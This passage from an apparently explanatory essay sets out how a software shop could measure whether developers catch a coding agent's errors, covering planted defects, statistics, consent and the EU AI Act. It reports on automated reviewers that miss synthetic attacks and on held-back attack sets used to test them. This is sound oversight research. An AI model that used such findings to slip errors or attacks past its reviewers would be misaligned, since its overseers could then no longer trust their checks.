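The planted errors must be harmless. For permission prompts, the shop could change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. For finished code, the shop could put the defect in a copy that its release system will block. A colleague outside the review would keep a list of the planted defects and remove each one after the reviewer decides.

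Software can produce the errors. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used with 917 students in an introductory programming course. When a language model wrote code that passed a set of hidden tests, the system had the model produce five faulty versions. It then showed the student the first version that ran but failed the tests, or the correct code if no version qualified. The students could see that tests had failed, so the study didn't measure how often people catch defects without that warning. The shop would need faulty versions that pass every test its developers can see but fail a hidden one.

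Planted errors may not resemble real ones. The students more often edited the code directly after an injected bug, and more often rewrote their instructions after a real one. Injected bugs were small faults in otherwise correct code, while real ones often came from a misunderstood request. The shop could reduce this problem by reusing errors its agent has made, including some errors of method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes one such error, observed in a computational biology laboratory. An agent that had to average the speeds of a group of flies used the speed of a single fly instead, and its answer happened to be close enough to pass.

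A test with only large errors would overstate how well reviewers do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% where it was right. The shop should therefore record separately whether a developer notices an error and whether the developer corrects it.

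Next, a computer should randomly choose which errors each developer sees and when. Every developer should see some errors early in a session and some late, so that the late results don't come mainly from the developers who click fastest, as they may have in Anthropic's study.

The shop also has to count false alarms to tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Some apparent false alarms will be real errors by the agent, so a second reviewer should check a sample.

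The base rate needs to vary because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Suppose 40 developers each answer 100 prompts a day for 20 working days. If one prompt in 20 is a planted danger, they see 4,000 planted dangers. At one in 200 they see 400, and at one in 10,000, which may be closer to ordinary work, they see eight. Eight is too few for the shop to measure detection directly at that rate, but it can measure how much detection falls between the two higher rates and extrapolate, with some risk of being wrong.

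Finally, the test should follow the same people for weeks. A single session can't show what happens once people are used to the agent, and a comparison of new and experienced users can't separate the effects of experience from other differences between the two groups.

### How many people the test needs

For a catch rate p measured on n independent attempts, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

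1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

If the rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, testing 1,053 people with one dangerous command each gives a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. Testing 40 people gives a margin of about ±11 points.

A small test can still be enough for some decisions. If five of 40 developers catch the command, the exact 95% confidence interval is 4% to 27%, so a safety plan that relies on developers to catch at least half of all dangerous commands would clearly be unsound. But the same test would be too small to show whether a new prompt design had raised the rate from 10% to 15%.

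Testing each person several times narrows the margin of error, but less than the same number of tests on different people would. If 40 developers each get ten planted commands, the 400 results aren't independent, because careful people catch more than careless ones. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 400 results are only as precise as about 143 independent ones, and the margin is nearly ±6 points instead of the roughly ±3 it would be if they were all independent.

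Comparisons need more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% over a session, the shop would need about 100 independent results from the early part and 100 from the late part. A company with a dozen developers would take a long time to collect that many, but it could pool its results with those of other companies that use the same agent and then reweight them to match its own staff. The agent's maker could help by building the test into the product.

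### Consent and the effect of being watched

Anthropic's paid testers knew they were being evaluated. The students in the bug-injection study learned at the start that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the interface didn't mark the injected ones. A university ethics committee approved that study.

Employees are in a weaker position than paid testers, because they may find it hard to refuse an employer and may fear that a missed error will count against them. The shop could announce that it will plant errors from time to time, without revealing when. It could have an outside researcher hold the individual results and give managers only the totals. Developers should be able to opt out without their manager knowing, and those who take part should learn afterwards which errors they missed. Opting out could bias the results, since the developers who leave may be the ones who check least.

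The announcement will also change how people behave. A developer who expects planted errors may reject more commands, both harmless and dangerous. The testers in Anthropic's study had an estimated sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8. If they had rejected 10% of harmless commands instead of 3%, they would have caught about 31% of dangerous ones, more than twice as many, without becoming better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Counting how many harmless commands developers reject would show whether this had happened.

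A short test that developers know about probably overstates the catch rate in ordinary weeks, because they review more cautiously during the test. Keeping the test secret would avoid this problem, but secrecy is hard to justify to employees and would last only until someone discovered a planted error. It is better to keep planting errors at a low rate indefinitely. The extra caution then becomes part of how developers normally work, so the measured rate applies to their everyday reviews.

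### Why results expire

Anthropic published the 13.6% figure on 7 August 2026. A week later, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so many users would no longer see the kind of prompt it had tested. The same announcement compares Anthropic's agent with OpenAI's Codex. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Anthropic's reviewer also changed during a two-week pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, and the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

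A better model can make reviewers look worse. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month. Developers catch 75% of the 50 that are easy to spot and 8% of the 50 that are hard, so they catch about 42 and miss 58. An update then removes 40 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. The developers now catch about 12 of the remaining 60. Their catch rate has fallen from 42% to 19%, even though they review exactly as before and fewer errors get through.

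For this reason, it is better to measure detection separately for each kind of error. After an update, the shop can estimate the new mix of errors and apply the reweighting formula, using kinds of error in place of groups of people. These separate rates should last longer than an overall rate.

| Measurement | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|
| **The agent's error rate** | A new model or a new kind of task |
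| **Overall catch rate** | A new model, task, interface or mix of staff |
| **Catch rate for one kind of error** | A new interface, or a large change in developers' skill |
| **Time needed to understand a given change** | A new interface, or staff who know the code better or worse |
| **How much detection falls as errors become rarer** | Perhaps nothing for years, since it depends mainly on people, but nobody has tested this with agents |

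When the interface changes, measuring how quickly and confidently people review results is a poor substitute for testing the findings again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned browser-agent interface that made people more confident in their wrong decisions but did not reduce the number of wrong results they accepted.

The shop should also hold back some planted errors. Apollo kept a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, to tell whether the reviewer had improved in general or only against the first set. Developers who have seen a planted error may likewise recognise it next time without reading any more carefully.

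### What the rules assume

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Systems that sort job applications, for example, count as high-risk, but the shop's coding agent normally would not. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

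These provisions assume, on weak evidence, that a suitable design and a well-informed person will together produce effective oversight. For example, the physicians in Pakistan still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice was wrong, despite their training.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors overseers catch. The Act does require companies to test high-risk systems against metrics they define in advance, and a company could include the catch rate. Companies must also declare the system's accuracy, but that doesn't measure how well a person checks its output. A regulator could argue that a company can't call oversight effective without evidence of the catch rate, but Article 14 doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

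For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each caught 13.6% of false matches, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%. If they tended to miss the same ones, the second person would add very little. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without measuring how often their misses overlap.

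In a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh reject the assumption that putting a person in the loop makes a system safe. They argue that overseers can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Otherwise, overseers risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to an agent's records, allow independent reviews, and give overseers time, training, staff and the authority to stop the agent.

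These conditions require more than a stop button, but the report doesn't call for organisations to measure whether overseers catch more errors when the conditions are met. It does call for incident reports, which would show errors that somebody eventually found but not the share that reviewers missed. The biology laboratory in the report retests its agents on the same tasks when models and prompts change. It could test the scientists who check the agents' work in much the same way.

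The report's warning about blame also applies to such a test. If developers catch few planted errors because the agent's records are unreadable, the employer should fix the records before judging the developers.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for requiring evidence about people and machines together. When the US regulator reviews a new control room, it considers whether the design helps staff stay vigilant and keeps their workload acceptable. Plant owners measure workload in validation tests.

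Employers may also have a financial reason to measure oversight. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion letter in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks should be able to explain what risk each human check controls. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. The letter comes from a technology vendor and contains no data on how many errors the checks caught, which the bank would need to decide whether to keep paying for them.
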